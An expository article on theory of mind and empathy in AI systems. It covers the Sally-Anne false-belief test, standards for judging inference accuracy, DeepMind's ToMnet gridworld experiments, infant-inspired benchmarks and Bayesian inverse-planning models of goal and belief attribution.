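# Theory of mind and empathy in AI systems: how machines infer mental states and whether the inferences are accurate

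## Theory of mind, empathy and what counts as an accurate inference

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to use them to predict behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who watches a woman search her purse and thinks "she wants her phone and believes it's in there". Psychologists first looked for this ability in chimpanzees and small children, and computer scientists have since looked for it in machines. Some build programs that infer what a person wants, and others give psychologists' tests to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. The interest is partly practical. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*, a review by researchers in psychiatry and computing, notes that a driverless car has to infer the mental states of pedestrians and human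 drivers to predict what they will do. People also turn to chatbots for emotional support, where the usual term is "empathy".

In all of this work, the observer (the person or system making the inference) never sees the mental state of the target (the person or agent whose state is being inferred). So the meaning of a claim that a machine infers feelings correctly 80 per cent of the time depends on what researchers compared its answers with, and they have used quite different standards.

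### The definition, and a chimpanzee named Sarah

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has one. They defined an individual as having a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict behaviour.

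Their subject, Sarah, was fourteen years old and had taken part in laboratory tests for ten years. She watched four thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas were overhead, outside the cage, outside with a box in the way, or outside with a box full of cement blocks in the way. After each tape, the trainer gave her two photographs, one of which showed the man solving the problem, and left the room to avoid giving the answer away. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks.

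Premack and Woodruff favoured the interpretation that Sarah believed the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them, but they admitted that this experiment could not show it. She might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it. Or she might have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would have done, which would have required some understanding of his purpose but not of what he knew.

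They also set accuracy aside as too difficult to study for the moment. In passing, they defined an ape's inferences as accurate if the ape makes them on exactly the occasions when humans do. This definition uses human judgement as the standard, which is a reasonable choice but not the only one.

### The Sally-Anne test

Several commentators on the chimpanzee paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, pointed out that predicting what someone will do is not enough to show a theory of mind. Bloom and German (2000) retell the argument in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose A knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees B looking for food. A may well expect B to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what B believes. In a better test, B would act on a belief that A knows is false.

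Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this idea into a test for children in 1983, with a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out playing. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified it so that they could give it to autistic children, and their version became the standard one. (Reviews sometimes credit Sally and Anne to Wimmer and Perner.) It runs as follows:

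1. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves.
2. While she is away, Anne takes the chocolate out of the basket and puts it in a box.
3. Sally comes back. Where will she look for the chocolate?

The right answer is the basket. Experimenters usually add control questions, such as where the chocolate really is and where it was at the start, to identify children who have lost track of the story. Four-year-olds tend to pass, while younger children tend to say that Sally will look in the box. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies of similar tests and found that preschoolers move from below chance to above it, across countries and many variations of the task. Because the youngest children do worse than they would by guessing, they must be applying a wrong rule.

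Sally's false belief lets the test distinguish between two rules a child might use to predict where she will look: "people look where things are", which doesn't involve minds, and "people look where they think things are". Without Anne in the story, the chocolate is still in the basket when Sally comes back, and both rules predict that she will look there. A right answer is then about equally probable under either rule, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Once Anne has moved the chocolate, the first rule predicts "box" and the second predicts "basket", so a right answer is evidence for the second. But a child who guesses between the two hiding places will pass half the time, so one pass by one child is weak evidence.

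Some children also have trouble with the true-belief version, which is awkward for the usual interpretation of false-belief tests. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) reported that the trouble disappeared after certain modifications to the task, and took this to support the usual interpretation.

Bloom and German wanted psychologists to stop treating the false-belief test as a measure of theory of mind in general. To pass, a child has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. Three-year-olds also fail when the question concerns an out-of-date photograph of a scene, which has no beliefs. Yet children too young to pass already show some sense of what others know. In one study that Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf were more likely to name it and point to it if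 their parent had been absent when it was put there. Bloom and German conclude that failing the test may mean very little, but that a pass by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be a major finding. That seems right for toddlers and chimpanzees, but a pass by a language model may mean less, because the model may have been trained on papers that describe the test.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Sally's belief that the chocolate is in the basket is a first-order belief because it is about the world. A second-order belief is about somebody else's belief. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* includes a story that shows the difference. Ayla moves a chocolate from a drawer to a toy box while Murat is out of the room. Murat passes the window and sees her do it, but she does not notice him. Murat now correctly believes that the chocolate is in the toy box, but Ayla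 thinks he believes it is still in the drawer, so her second-order belief is false.

The test question is "Where does Ayla think that Murat will look for the chocolate?", and the correct answer is the drawer. A child who answers "toy box" may have ignored beliefs altogether and said where the chocolate is, or may have said where Murat will actually look without considering what Ayla thinks. Children usually pass such tests a couple of years after they pass the Sally and Anne test. Beliefs can be nested further ("Mary knows that John thinks..."), though Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four steps before people become uncomfortable.

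### What people mean by empathy

Empathy has a less settled definition. Cuff, Brown and colleagues examined 43 definitions in the research literature, which differed on points including whether empathy is cognitive or affective. Zaki et al. (2016), in *Empathy*, define it as the ability and tendency to share and understand others' internal states, so their definition covers two abilities, sharing and understanding.

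An example from Batson (2009), in *These Things Called Empathy*, illustrates three senses of empathy. Suppose a friend is losing her job. If you understand from what she says and does that she is hurt and scared, that is *cognitive empathy*. If you begin to feel scared yourself, that is *affective empathy*, or sharing what another person feels. If you want things to go better for her, for her own sake, that is *empathic concern*, or caring. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, divide empathy in much the same way, into understanding, "feeling with" and caring.

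Theory of mind can supply cognitive empathy. The two are nearly the same when the mental state is a feeling, but theory of mind also covers beliefs, such as where someone thinks an object is. It cannot by itself make an observer share a feeling or care about the person who has it. Someone can work out that a friend is scared without becoming scared or sorry. Effective concern may well require theory of mind, since it is hard to help with a fear one has not noticed, but a swindler can use the same knowledge to exploit someone. So when a machine passes a false-belief test or names the emotion in a photograph of a face, the result is evidence about its cognitive empathy but does not show whether it shares or cares about anyone's feelings.

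### Standards of accuracy

Batson adds that you could be wrong about your friend, at least in the nuances and details. Saying that an observer is wrong requires a standard to compare the inference with. Studies of people and machines use five: the recorded state of an artificial agent, the judgement of other observers, a test's answer key, the target's own report, and the target's later behaviour.

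Suppose you and a colleague are arguing about how to release new software. She wants to try it on a few customers first, and you want to release it to everyone. After an hour she writes, "fine, do it your way". An observer, who might be you or a program that reads the office chat, infers that she is annoyed and still thinks her plan was better. The table gives one set of invented results for that inference.

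| Standard | What the check turns up | "She is annoyed" | "She still prefers her plan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded state (if the colleague were a software agent) | Its memory rates her plan at 70% likely to succeed and yours at 55%; it has no entry for annoyance | Cannot be scored | Right |
| Other observers | Eight of ten people who read the exchange call her annoyed; they split evenly on what she believes | Right | Undecided |
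| Answer key | The test's author wrote the item to illustrate calm but unconvinced agreement | Wrong | Right |
| Her own report | That evening she says that she was in a hurry, was not annoyed, and had come round to your view | Wrong | Wrong |
| Later behaviour | She works on the release without complaint, and next month proposes a small trial for the next product | Probably wrong | Probably right |

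None of these results is far-fetched, yet the observer's score ranges from two out of two wrong to nearly all right, depending on the row. Each row takes something for granted, so it is hard to argue that one is the truth and the rest are approximations to it.

The **recorded state** can be checked directly by reading the program's memory. But a programmer chose to label a certain number "belief", and the label is fair only if the agent acts on that number and revises it when it sees something new. If the number has no effect on what the agent does, an observer who guesses it correctly has not inferred a belief. The standard also cannot be used to check inferences about anything the programmer left out, such as annoyance in the table. Nor can it be used for the real colleague, who keeps no such record. The table includes this row only because we also described her as a software agent.

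Using **other observers** as the standard assumes that they had the relevant evidence and do not share a mistake. Eight out of ten readers may take "fine" as a sign of annoyance when the colleague is not annoyed. Such a shared mistake matters a great deal if the aim is to find out whether the colleague is annoyed, but not if the aim is to find out whether a machine interprets people as other people do. Agreement is the right measure for the second aim, and it is Premack and Woodruff's sense of accuracy.

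An **answer key** presupposes that the question has one right answer and that the test's writers know it. Benchmarks, the standardised tests that developers use to track AI systems, rely on such keys. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe them as sets of questions with a single correct response each, known as the "ground truth". The term is reasonable for Sally because she has no mental life outside the story, and the story settles what she believes, provided she did not peek. But somebody had to decide what the writer of "fine, do it your way" feels, so the key is the judgement of one more observer, or of a small panel with the disagreements removed.

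**The target's own report** comes from the person who was there, and for feelings it seems to me too obvious a standard to do without. It assumes that she knew her state, remembers it, has words for it and is willing to describe it, and any of these assumptions can fail. Young children can fail to report even their own recent beliefs. In one test, a child says what she thinks is in a sweet tube, sees that it holds a pencil, and is then asked what she had thought was inside. Younger children typically do not acknowledge that they were mistaken. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* describes an experiment in which children named a target and fired a toy gun. The experimenter secretly manipulated the outcome, and the children then had to say which target they had meant to hit. Typically developing four-year-olds answered correctly, while autistic children named the target that the shot had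 hit. Adults also misreport their states, sometimes deliberately. The colleague, for example, has to work with you tomorrow, so she may say that she was only in a hurry.

**Later behaviour** is an attractive standard because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and fits the idea that a theory of mind is for making predictions. But using it means assuming that the state lasted until the behaviour occurred and that this state alone caused the behaviour. Someone who works on the release without complaint may be content, or may be furious but behaving professionally. As with the chocolate that stays in the basket, when several states of mind would lead to the same act, predicting the act correctly does not show that the observer inferred the right state.

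Scores based on different standards therefore cannot be compared directly. A program that identifies a simulated agent's goal nearly every time is doing a different task from a chatbot that usually agrees with human readers about a message. We cannot tell from either result how often the program or the chatbot would match what the colleague says she felt.

### Two routes to a machine that infers minds

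Some researchers build theory of mind into AI systems by writing a program, or training a network, specifically to estimate an agent's goals or beliefs from its actions. They decide in advance which states the system will estimate, which makes it natural to test it on artificial agents whose states they have recorded. According to *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*, AI research has tended to address separate components of theory of mind in this way rather than the whole, perhaps because components are easier to model.

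Other researchers test for the ability in models already trained on text, rather than building a system for the purpose. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, these models are first trained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it, and developers then usually train them further to follow instructions. No step requires a model to represent what anyone believes. But stories and conversations are full of people acting on beliefs, some of them false, and a model that kept track of these beliefs would presumably predict the text better. Because the models answer in words, researchers have mostly tested them with written stories and an answer key. They disagree about what a correct answer means, since the Sally and Anne story may appear many times in the training text. Keller and Eisenmann take that worry seriously, but they reject the argument that a system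 trained only to predict text must therefore be reciting from memory.

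## Experiments on artificial agents whose goals and beliefs are known

Researchers who build an artificial agent know its goals and beliefs, so they can check an observer's guesses against them. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. The team, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, built ToMnet, a neural network that observes other programs and predicts what they will do. ToMnet has no built-in definition of a goal or a belief, unlike the rival approach, inverse planning, which starts from a hand-written model of how a rational agent acts.

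The agents move through "gridworlds", mazes of 11 by 11 squares with a few walls and four coloured objects. At each step an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. Each run through a maze, called an episode, ends when the agent walks onto an object (which counts as consuming it) or runs out of time. ToMnet receives the whole maze and every move as input, but not the agent's program, its rewards or any label identifying the agent.

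### How ToMnet works

ToMnet consists of three smaller networks:

1. The *character net* reads what the agent did in past episodes. It converts each episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists up. The total summarises how this particular agent tends to behave.
2. The *mental state net* reads the current episode up to the present step, together with the character summary, and produces a second list of numbers. This list can hold whatever matters about the agent's situation now, such as which objects it has already come across.
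3. The *prediction net* takes both lists and the current layout of the maze. It gives probabilities for the agent's next move, for which object it will end up consuming, and for which squares it will visit.

Training adjusts all three networks together to improve the predictions. The numbers in the lists come to represent whatever information helps with this, and nobody decides in advance what that information will be.

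Each training example consists of some past behaviour by one agent and a question about what the same agent does in a new maze. The agent changes from example to example, so memorising one agent's habits helps little. The network has to learn how to infer an unfamiliar agent's characteristics from a few episodes, which is a form of meta-learning. Except for the simplest agents, training used 2 million batches of 16 examples. After training, the connections in the network stay fixed, and only the two lists change when ToMnet observes a new agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues call the fixed part a "general theory of mind" and the impression of one agent an "agent-specific theory of mind".

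### Random agents

The simplest agents in the study have no goals. Each picks among five moves at random, using its own fixed probabilities regardless of the maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating sets of probabilities that add up to one. The distribution's concentration, *a*, determines how evenly the agents spread their choices. When *a* is 0.01, nearly every agent has one move that it makes almost every time, while at 3 most agents use all five moves fairly often. Agents with the same value of *a* belong to one "species". The researchers trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each species, showing it between zero and ten past moves per agent.

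An exact best prediction exists in this case. If an agent has made N moves, and n of them were "left", the chance that its next move is "left" is

(n + *a*) / (N + 5*a*)

It is as if the observer had already seen each of the five moves *a* times before the agent did anything, and then added the real moves to these imaginary ones. The formula gives the following chances of "left":

| Moves seen so far | *a* = 0.01 | *a* = 3 |
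|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Left | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Left, up | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Left, five times | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The *prior* is what the observer expects of an agent it has not yet seen, given the species, and the *posterior* is what it expects after seeing the agent move. Before any moves, the prediction for each of the five moves is 0.20 for both species, because any of them could be the agent's favourite. But the priors still differ in how much one move reveals. A single "left" almost certainly reveals the agent's favourite if every agent in the species has one, but reveals little if agents mix their moves.

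ToMnet's predictions came close to the formula's. A network tested on a species other than the one it was trained on did worse, as expected of an observer with the wrong prior. The researchers also trained a network on both species at once, so that it had to infer each agent's species as well. Suppose that half the agents come from each species. A single "left" is equally probable under both, so the odds stay even. If the agent then goes left again, the chance that it belongs to the species with favourites rises to about 79 per cent, because the probability of a second "left" is 0.96 for that species and 0.25 for the other. If it makes some other move, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The jointly trained network learned to adjust its predictions in this way.

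Rabinowitz and colleagues say these results are unsurprising, since networks trained in this way generally learn to approximate the best inference. Accurate prediction alone also doesn't show that a network has inferred mental states, because a random agent has no goals or beliefs, and a network could learn the same things about loaded dice.

### Agents that want something

In the next experiments, each agent had its own rewards for consuming the four objects, usually high for one and close to zero for the rest. It received a small penalty for every step and planned the best possible route. After seeing one complete past episode, ToMnet made predictions about a new maze that broadly matched what the agent did. It could also make predictions from isolated moves taken from up to ten past episodes, and these improved with more moves. With no past moves, it still predicted better than chance,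 because all such agents share some behaviour. For example, they leave corners, and an agent shut in with a single object will consume it to avoid further penalties.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet only to predict behaviour. When they limited its summary of each agent's character to two numbers and plotted the summaries for 100 agents, agents that preferred the same object still appeared close together. So the summary contained the agent's goal, at least in a form that people could read off a chart.

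A harder version resembles the false-belief test, in which a right answer counts only if the rule "people look where things are" would have produced a wrong one. The researchers penalized a fifth of the agents fifty times as heavily for each step, so these agents generally went for the nearest object. An agent that walks to a nearby green object may like green or may just be avoiding a longer walk, but one that passes other objects to reach a distant orange one must want orange. ToMnet's predictions were consistent with this reasoning. When an agent had walked a long way to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in the new maze. When an agent had walked a short way to the green one, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take something close by.

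### Agents that cannot see everything

The agents so far saw the whole maze and planned perfectly. Rabinowitz and colleagues then turned to three species of agents that were themselves neural networks, trained by trial and error to reach a star and then consume a preferred object. *Blind* agents received only their previous move and reward, which they could remember. *Sighted agents without memory* saw a 5-by-5 window of squares around them. *Sighted agents with memory* had the same window and could also remember what they had seen.

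The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 others. Each set was less varied than 120 separately trained agents would have been, because it came from 30 trained networks, ten per species. The researchers turned each network into four agents by relabelling the objects, so that an agent that preferred blue became one that preferred pink. The test agents were also trained by the same method as the training agents, starting from different random numbers.

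On the held-out agents, the full ToMnet typically assigned a probability of about 0.48 (converted from the paper's error scores) to the move the agent actually made. Guessing evenly among five moves would give 0.20, and a version with neither a character net nor a mental state net gave about 0.33. The predictions depended heavily on the agent's identity, since the figure fell to about 0.18, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers swapped in a different agent's character summary.

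ToMnet also learned the habits of each species without species labels. It predicted that blind agents would continue until they hit a wall, that sighted agents without memory would consume whatever they came across, and that those with memory would explore and look for the star. When the researchers added a constraint that simplified the character summary, they discovered that the agents without memory fell into two groups, one that followed walls clockwise and another that followed them anticlockwise.

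### The Sally-Anne test in a maze

To give agents false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues sometimes moved objects in the maze where the agents couldn't see them. Whenever an agent stepped on the star, there was a one-in-ten chance that the four objects would instantly swap places. An agent with a 5-by-5 window could see a change up to two squares away. If the swap happened further off, the agent's input didn't change, and it kept acting as if the objects were where it had last seen them.

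The researchers then set up a version of the Sally-Anne story. An agent that preferred blue saw the blue object, walked away from it to reach the star, and would normally turn back. While the agent was at the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent became much less likely to turn back if the swap happened within its view, but its behaviour did not change if the swap happened out of view. ToMnet received the whole maze as input, so it could see every swap, like the child who watches Anne move the chocolate. It predicted the same pattern, including that an agent would head for the blue object's old location after a swap the agent could not see.

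ToMnet's predictions matched the agents' behavior less closely for swaps in randomly generated mazes. It predicted that distant changes would affect an agent less than close ones, but it did not learn a sharp boundary between what the agent could and could not see, and it overestimated how much the agent would react to changes outside the agent's field of view. This may be ordinary imprecision, but it would also be expected if the network had learned only that things matter less to an agent the further away they are, regardless of whether the agent can see them.

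Two further experiments bear on that possibility. In one, agents had windows of different sizes, from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and ToMnet had to infer from each agent's past behaviour how far it could see. ToMnet predicted that agents with smaller windows would miss more of the swaps, so it cannot have been using one distance rule for all of them. In the other, the researchers trained ToMnet on episodes without swaps, and its predictions about swaps followed much the same pattern, so it had not just memorised how agents react to them. Neither result rules out a separate distance rule for each agent, though, and it is hard to see how any result in this world could. The agents see everything inside a square window and nothing outside it, so a rule based on what an agent can see and a rule based on what is near enough to it always make the same predictions.

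### Predicting what agents would report

A prediction that an agent will go to the wrong place implies that the agent has a false belief but does not state what it is. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore trained the agents to report, at every step, where they believed each object was, giving a probability for each of the 121 squares and for the object being absent. They used these reports as labels to train ToMnet, then tested whether it could predict them from an agent's movements alone. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents with small windows would more often hold out-of-date beliefs, though again with no sharp boundary.

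By the standard set in the first section, it is fair to label a number in a program "belief" only if the agent acts on that number. These reports do not quite meet that standard. The network that controls an agent computes both its moves and its reports from an internal memory, but the reports have no effect on the moves, and Rabinowitz and colleagues note that they are not "causal". An observer could therefore predict a report perfectly and still be wrong about the agent's next move. In one maze, a swap put the preferred blue object directly above an agent. Its reports about the objects changed at once, but its next move was only slightly more likely to be upwards, and it did not respond strongly until the step after.

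The agents' reports of their beliefs are nonetheless a much better record than anyone has for a person. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on access to the beliefs of others, which real observers lack, and that nobody could predict a person's beliefs about every aspect of the world. They also did not limit what ToMnet could see, whereas an observer in ordinary life often has to work out what someone else knows while being unsure of the facts. For example, someone who reads a colleague's "fine, do it your way" may not know what customers have told her or what she concluded from it. ToMnet was tested on new agents, but only of kinds it had seen in training. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that ToMnet dealt only with artificial agents in "small toy environments". The good scores therefore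 show that a network can learn to infer hidden states when given plenty of examples and, for beliefs, the correct answers as well, but they do not give an accuracy rate that would apply to people.

### The shortcut objection

Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, doubt that experiments like these show theory of mind even in the maze. Training rewards a network only for its score, so if a simpler rule scores as well, the network may learn that rule instead. Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut. A network may therefore not need theory of mind for a task, even if people do.

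Aru and colleagues illustrate this with *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), an experiment that three of the four had helped carry out. It imitated a study of chimpanzees in which a subordinate animal competes for food with a dominant one. The artificial subordinate learned to take food that the dominant agent could not see and to leave food that it could see. The dominant agent's position and orientation, together with the position of the food, are enough to determine the right choice, so the subordinate could have succeeded without working out the other's point of view. Aru and colleagues also list ToMnet's false-belief test among the tasks with a similar weakness, because positions and distances might be enough there too. They call these potential shortcuts and say they have not shown that any of the networks used them.

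One reply is that in such a simple world, an agent that works out from position and orientation whether food is in the other's view has, in a sense, worked out what the other can see. I think this is fair for the maze. An observer that understood seeing would differ from one that relied on the angle only if conditions changed, for example if the dominant agent wore a blindfold and the observer had to change its prediction. A network's performance in situations unlike its training is therefore better evidence of understanding than its score in familiar ones.

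Aru and colleagues also point out that chimpanzees, infants and busy adults may all rely on shortcuts, so machines are not unusual in using them. But the Sally-Anne test checks an ability that children acquired elsewhere, whereas the networks mostly trained on the kind of task they were then tested on. Language models raise a similar worry. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found theory-of-mind tasks on which spurious correlations alone gave up to 99 per cent accuracy. Aru and colleagues recommend training agents in varied, open-ended worlds. They also want researchers to look for the parts of a network that represent other agents, remove them, and see whether the network can still do the task.

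### Tests borrowed from infant research

In 2021, two groups tested networks like ToMnet on unfamiliar situations, using experiments originally designed for infants. Infants cannot answer questions, but they tend to look longer at events they did not expect. The researchers replaced looking time with the network's prediction error, so a video counts as surprising if the network predicted it badly.

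Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, showed networks eight short videos of a simple shape moving around a grid, followed by a test video. In the preference task, the shape goes to the same one of two objects all eight times, always in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. An observer that has understood the shape's preference should expect it to go to the same object in its new place, while one that has learned only the route should expect it to go to the old place, where the other object now is. The networks see both outcomes, and a network that guessed would find the correct one less surprising half the time.

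Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modelled on ToMnet. On the preference task, two of them scored about 48 per cent because they tended to predict that the shape would go to whichever object was closer. The third scored 26 per cent, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it was following a wrong rule, as the youngest children's scores do on the false-belief test. The researchers conclude that it had learned a preference for a place. All three also scored close to 50 per cent when they had to tie a preference to a particular agent. They did far better at predicting efficient routes, scoring 93 to almost 100 per cent on two versions of that task. But two of them still predicted efficient routes for a shape that had already been taking pointless detours, which infants do not do.

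The networks failed even though they had done well on their training videos, which included shapes with consistent preferences. In those videos the objects were right beside the shape, but in the test they were further away. The training videos also included examples of navigation, but the networks could not combine the two.

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) uses 3D animations in which agents climb ramps, jump over walls and cross gaps to reach objects. The researchers adapted ToMnet to these scenes and called it ToMnet-G. When tested only on kinds of trial it had trained on, ToMnet-G rated the surprising video as more surprising than the expected one 90 per cent of the time, about as often as a single human rater (91 per cent). When the researchers left one kind of trial per scenario out of training, it scored 65 per cent on the missing kinds, and when they left out a whole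 scenario, it scored 71 per cent on that scenario. In one kind of trial, the surprising video shows an agent passing through a wall. Without training on such trials, ToMnet-G ranked only 5 per cent of these pairs correctly.

Even the 90 per cent score depends partly on a shortcut. In two of the four kinds of preference trial, the less attractive object is also behind the harder obstacle. A model can then answer correctly by assuming that agents avoid hard obstacles, without knowing what this agent likes, and ToMnet-G scored 100 per cent on these trials. In the other two kinds, both objects were equally hard to reach, and it scored 57 and 67 per cent. Inverse-planning models did much better on both benchmarks. One scored 94 per cent on each of Shu and colleagues' held-out tests. Another, from Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically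 Bayesian Theory of Mind*, scored about 95 per cent or more on every infant task.

These networks may have had too little to learn from. Gandhi and colleagues supplied 28,000 training episodes and Shu and colleagues 1,920 trials, compared with the tens of millions of examples used to train ToMnet. Shu and colleagues say that training from scratch on their videos alone will not work and suggest that broader training might help, which could be right. But an infant probably needs only the eight introductory videos, plus whatever it already knew.

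Both benchmarks also change the standard of accuracy by counting a video as "surprising" if it would surprise an infant or an adult. Shu and colleagues confirmed this with ratings from 300 people. Neither benchmark tests false beliefs, and the networks failed at something that developmental psychologists regard as easier than understanding them.

### Later observer networks

Researchers have since extended ToMnet in several directions, mostly still with artificial agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues had suggested that a system might learn about others' beliefs from its own, which it can access. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) follows this idea and compares a network that only predicts others' behaviour with one that also learns to represent their beliefs. After training on 25 maps, the network that represented beliefs predicted behaviour correctly 69.45 per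 cent of the time, compared with 67.57 per cent for the other. Representing beliefs therefore helped only slightly, and this was the largest gain at any stage.

*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) reports that a small network trained only on first-order beliefs, such as where Sally thinks the chocolate is, generalises to higher-order beliefs, or beliefs about beliefs.

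*ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet from single agents to teams. Teammates' actions depend partly on what the observer does, so the network also takes a profile of the observer as input. It averages the summaries of past episodes, whereas ToMnet adds them up. Averaging five identical summaries gives the same result as one summary, so unless the number of episodes stays constant, the network could fail to reproduce the difference between 0.25 and 0.40 in the table above.

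In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), the observer cooperates with a partner in Overcooked, a game about running a kitchen together. Its network estimates the partner's intention from a fixed list that includes picking up an onion from the pile, and it is trained on correct labels from the game. The fixed list and labels make the inferences easy to check and useful to the observer. But the network cannot infer an intention missing from the list, and a human partner could easily have one, such as letting a friend win.

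## Models of rational action compared with human observers' judgements

The inverse-planning models that outscored networks like ToMnet on the infant tests are built on the assumption that an agent does roughly what makes sense given what it wants and believes, so they do not have to learn from examples that agents pursue goals. The approach comes from psychology. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people understand one another's actions, and their *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011) applied it to beliefs and desires together. The researchers wanted to explain human judgement, so they compared their models with human observers rather than with a record of what an agent wanted.

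### Running a planner backwards

An inverse-planning model starts with a planner, a program that takes a belief and a desire and works out how probable each action is. Bayes' rule then runs the planner backwards:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, and the planner supplies the term before it. The observer multiplies these two terms for each combination of belief and desire it considers, then scales the results to add up to one. A combination gains probability if it would have made the observed action likely.

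People do not always choose the best action, so the planner usually follows a "noisy-rational" rule:

P(action | belief, desire) = exp(β × U(action)) / (sum of exp(β × U) over all available actions)

U is the action's expected utility, or how well the action should turn out for someone with that belief and desire. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow utility. The target picks at random when β = 0 and nearly always picks the best action when β is high.

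Suppose someone is standing in a corridor with a café at one end and a library at the other, and the two goals are equally likely. A step towards the place the walker wants is worth +1, and a step away is worth −1. With β = 1, a walker who wants the café steps towards it with probability e / (e + 1/e), which is 0.88. A walker who wants the library steps towards the café with probability 0.12. After one step towards the café, the observer therefore gives the café a probability of 0.88. After two, the products are 0.88² and 0.12², and the café's share of their sum is 0.98. Other values of β give very different answers:

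| β | Probability of café after one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.998 | Over 0.999 |

Suppose the walker is on the phone and pacing at random. After the first step, the observer still assigns a probability of 0.88 to one end or the other as the goal, and after two steps in the same direction, 0.98. Ten random steps split evenly between the two directions only about a quarter of the time. After any other split, the observer is at least 98 per cent sure that the walker is heading for a particular end, even though the walker has no goal.

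The arithmetic is correct, but the observer considered only two explanations and left out random pacing with no goal. If random pacing is added as a third explanation and all three start equally likely, then after two steps towards the café, the probability is 0.75 for the café and 0.24 for random pacing. The high probabilities in the table therefore depend on someone having listed the right explanations and chosen a suitable β.

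### The food trucks

The best-known test of such a model is in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017). People watched animations of a triangle, representing a hungry student, moving around a simple campus. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. In one animation, the student leaves his office and can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

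Most people conclude that the student likes Mexican food best, although no Mexican truck appears. If he had preferred Korean, he would have had no reason to take the walk, and if he had preferred Lebanese, he would have stayed when he found it. He must therefore have hoped to find the Mexican truck, and he must prefer Korean to Lebanese. The model reaches the same answer by computing how probable the whole path is under each combination of tastes and initial beliefs. This also requires rules for what the student can see from each square and how what he sees changes his beliefs.

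Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the model's predictions for 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people saw a customer's paths but not the food carts, and had to work out where the carts were. They knew that the customer preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. If he looks in the north spot, then the west, and returns to the north, the likely arrangement is B in the north, A (closed) in the west and C in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose that arrangement, which was also the model's answer. Unlike ToMnet, these observers learned about the world by watching someone who could see more of it than they could.

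The researchers also tested versions of the model with a part removed, and a formula that used only movement cues, such as whether the student was heading towards a truck. The table shows how well each one's predictions correlated with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
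| Target always knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the target nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A movement formula that contains no mental states matched people's judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did, although Baker and colleagues note that its predictions bunched into two clusters. The argument for the full model is that it did well on all three tasks with one set of assumptions, whereas the researchers had to refit the movement formula for each experiment. The figure for desires is less impressive than it sounds, because the 73 scenarios fall into seven types, and within each type the model's predictions had almost no relation to how people rated the student's tastes.

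These correlations don't measure whether anyone judged the student correctly, because the student was a triangle following paths the researchers had designed, and it had no real favourite food. The researchers also excluded five of their original 78 scenarios because the paths were inconsistent with a rational agent. They chose β to fit the participants' ratings, at 2.5 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second, so it describes how erratic people expect a hungry student to be, which may differ from how erratic hungry students are.

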